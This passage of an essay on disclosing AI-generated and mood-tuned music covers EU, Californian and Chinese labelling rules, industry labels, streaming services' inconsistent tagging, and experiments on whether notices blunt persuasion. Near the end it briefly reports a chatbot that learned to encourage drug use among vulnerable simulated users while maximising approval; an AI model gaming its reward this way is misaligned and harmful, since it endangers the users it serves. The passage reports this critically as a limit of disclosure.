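The stated purpose can also be too vague to help. "To personalise your experience" would fit both versions of the "Calm" app described earlier. 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities lists a promise of "personalised services" as an example of poor wording because it doesn't explain what the personalisation involves. A regulator could use that guidance against a music service, but would first need to find out what the service was maximising.

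The Digital Services Act also comes close, by requiring online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems. But these parameters are mostly inputs, such as what someone has played and when. A platform can describe all of them accurately without revealing that it uses them to keep people listening.

### What the music industry tells listeners

In July 2026 IFPI and the RIAA, the record companies' international and American trade bodies, announced two voluntary labels for music made with generative AI. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines an "AI-Generated" recording as one in which AI produced all or most of the creative elements. Smithsonian Magazine reports that AI lead vocals or key instrumental parts are enough for a recording to qualify. In an "AI-Assisted" recording, people perform the lead vocal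 and main instruments, but AI supplies some of the expression.

The labels cover only the sound recording, so a song needs neither label if a language model writes the words and tune and a human band performs them. The proposed icons are also easy to confuse, because "AI" in capitals means generated and "ai" in lower case means assisted. The EU code calls for a capitalised "AI" on every deep fake, so the lower-case icon would not meet the code's design rules on an assisted song with a cloned voice.

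Artists, labels and distributors apply these tags themselves, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. Tagging honestly may put them at a disadvantage. Australia's official charts have excluded wholly AI-generated tracks since the end of August, DW reports, and Deezer has promised to keep them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

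Missing labels can also mislead people who have learned to look for them. Suppose, as in the figures given earlier, that half of 1,000 uploads are AI-generated and uploaders pass off a third of those as human-made. Then 667 tracks have no label, and about 167 of these (a quarter) are AI-generated. The share would be much lower among the songs people play, but a listener still can't treat a missing label as proof that a person made the music.

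A leaked report from one of the three major record companies shows how uneven labelling still is. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) summarises the Guardian's investigation of it. Some AI tracks with millions of plays had no label, and the same release could have a label on one service but not on another. The services responded differently when the newspaper showed them examples:

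| Service | How it handles AI music | Response to the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Labels an "AI persona" only if listeners might mistake it for a human | Acts that presented themselves as human still had no label at publication |
| Apple Music | Relies on labels and distributors to add tags | Asked them to review the tracks and update the tags |
| YouTube | Applies its usual content rules to all uploads | Updated the tracks |
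| Deezer | Detects AI music automatically | Said a future update would probably catch them |
| Tidal | Plans to ban AI music from mid-December | Did not reply |

The leaked report rated Deezer the most consistent, but Deezer said that uploaders can use tools to remove the traces its detector looks for. Record companies compete with AI music and have campaigned for AI labels, so they have an interest in finding failures. Houghton gives no figure for how many AI tracks the services labelled correctly, so the examples show that labels are unreliable but not how often they fail.

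Even a perfect label on a streaming service wouldn't reach people who hear the song in a shop unless they looked it up, and few shoppers would. A writer for Music Business Worldwide identified a song playing in a branch of the British clothes chain Next and looked up the artist, Sunlashed. Deezer labelled the act as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music did not.

### California, China and the missing purpose

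California's AI Transparency Act resembles the EU's marking rule. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer a free detection tool, and let users add a label that people can notice. California's legislature chose the same start date as the EU, 2 August 2026.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, do more to make the label noticeable. When a service's audio needs an open label, the company can use speech, a visible notice in the player, or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". Unlike hosts under Article 50, Chinese platforms must also check uploads for marks and label suspected AI content themselves.

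The next table compares what people are told under these schemes. "Sensing" means that a system measures or infers something about the listener, "objective" means the effect the system is meant to produce, and "sponsor" means who pays for that effect.

| Scheme | Origin | Sensing | Objective | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 marks | Only if someone checks | No | No | No |
| Article 50 deep-fake labels | Yes | No | No | No |
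| Article 50 emotion-recognition notice | No | Yes, if biometric | No | No |
| EU data protection law | No | Yes | Yes, often vaguely | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Partly | Partly | Ranking parameters only | For advertisements |
| IFPI and RIAA labels | Yes, if the uploader is honest | No | No | No |
| California | Mostly if someone checks | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| US radio sponsorship rules | No | No | No | Yes |

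The last row shows that disclosure rules for music don't have to be about technology. American radio stations that accept money to play a song must announce it on air, because listeners would otherwise assume the station chose the song on merit. This is close to a purpose disclosure, although it covers who paid and not what effect they wanted.

The only general requirement for companies to state a purpose is in data protection law, which doesn't cover a shop that plays the same music to everyone. Shops usually need a licence to play recorded music, but licences exist to pay rights holders, not to inform customers. No code for shop music appears to require a sign explaining what the music is for.

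### Does telling people weaken the effect?

In the November survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 80% of respondents wanted labels on all AI music, Wendel reports. But in the test of Suno described earlier, labels did not significantly change the emotions people reported.

A larger experiment with text had much the same result. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some people that an AI expert had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds.

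Labels may still have some effect. If the three groups were about equal in size and individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. It could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction in the persuasive effect.

In a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi of nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK, labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think they were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines as false. It may not carry over to a piano piece, which makes no factual claim for listeners to doubt.

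Origin labels also don't tell people that anyone is trying to influence them. Experiments on "nudges", small changes to how someone presents a choice, have tested this kind of disclosure more directly. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. The preselected option still influenced people's answers after the researchers told them about it. Bruns and colleagues (2018) tested a preselected donation towards reducing carbon emissions. They told some people that the preselection might influence them, some what its purpose was, and some both. None of these notices significantly reduced its effect.

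The closest thing to a test of a sign about shop music took place in three snack shops at Dutch railway stations. Kroese and colleagues (2016) moved healthier snacks next to the till in two of the shops and put up a sign explaining why in one of them. Both shops sold more of the healthier snacks, and the sign made no clear difference. But the study tried each arrangement in only one shop, so other differences between the shops could have affected the result.

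These nudges also had aims that most people share. Customers may not mind a shop helping them to eat better, but they might be annoyed to learn that it plays slow music so that they'll spend more. In a 2003 review of research on warnings, Wood and Quinn found that people who know a persuasive message is coming generally resist it more. They do this partly by thinking of counter-arguments, which doesn't work against the tempo of music.

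One experiment suggests that a notice about music can protect people's judgement. Gorn, Goldberg and Basu (1993) used music to put people in a good or bad mood and asked them to rate loudspeakers. People in a good mood gave higher ratings, but not when the researchers had made them aware that the music had caused their mood. If this is right, people can discount a feeling once they know where it came from. But this is a single laboratory study, and Gorn's better-known experiment on music in advertising has not replicated well.

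Disclosure may therefore work differently for each kind of influence. A shopper who knows why the music is cheerful might be less likely to mistake their own good mood for liking a coat, but they might still feel just as cheerful and walk just as slowly. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting up a sign in a real shop and measuring its sales.

A notice could even strengthen the music's effect. People who used mislabelled self-help tapes thought they had improved in whichever area the label named. A notice such as "We tune this music to calm you" might similarly help people relax, or at least believe they have relaxed. That is welcome if the app works, but it also gives a company whose music is useless a reason to display such a notice.

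### What a useful notice would say

A purpose disclosure should name the score that the system is trying to raise, because that determines what it will play. It should also say what the system measures and how to turn the tuning off, and name anyone else who set the goal or paid for it. The four cases from the discussion of manipulation might have notices like these:

| Case | Possible notice |
|---|---|
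| Calming app | "This music adapts to your pulse. We adjust it to raise the calm you report. Tap to stop adjusting." |
| Streaming service | "We use what you've played to guess your mood, and choose tracks that keep you listening longer. Tap to turn this off." |
| Shop | "We choose our music to encourage you to stay longer and buy more." |
| Warehouse | "We change the music to increase the number of parcels you pack. Press here for silence." |

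Each of these takes a few seconds to read, and a regulator could check it against the company's software. For example, "to help you relax" would be false if a company with a reward like LUCID's put most of the weight on engagement, even if relaxation had a small weight. The company would also need to update the notice whenever a change in the weights altered the main goal.

Disclosure is harder to word when the effect is probably tiny. A sign claiming that music makes people spend more could mislead them, because the evidence from shops is consistent with no effect. "We choose our music to encourage you" avoids this problem because it describes the shop's aim without promising that the music works.

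### The case against relying on notices

The most familiar objection is that people ignore notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this by asking 543 students to join a made-up social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. About 98% missed that clause. More people would read a one-line message before a playlist than a long contract, but they would probably stop noticing it after a week, especially if every app had one.

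Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that tells people it aims to keep them listening might likewise feel free to pursue that aim harder.

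A notice is also of little use to people who can't act on it, such as the packer and the four-year-old in the earlier examples. For the packer, the silence button matters more than the explanation.

Finally, a company can disclose only what it knows. The chatbot that learned to encourage drug use among a vulnerable 2% of simulated users was maximising approval. An accurate notice of that goal would not have warned those users about the method, because nobody had chosen it. Similarly, a streaming service could truthfully announce that it maximises listening time without knowing that it does so partly by keeping a few people awake.

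Notices can still be useful when listeners don't read them, because a company that has to state its objective can get into trouble for lying about it. Their main benefit may come through regulators and journalists rather than through listeners changing their minds.

The default setting probably does more to protect listeners directly than the wording of the notice. The nudge experiments suggest that preselected options still influence people who know about them. If mood-tuning were off until a listener chose a goal and turned it on, most people who didn't care either way would probably leave it off, whether or not they had read the notice.
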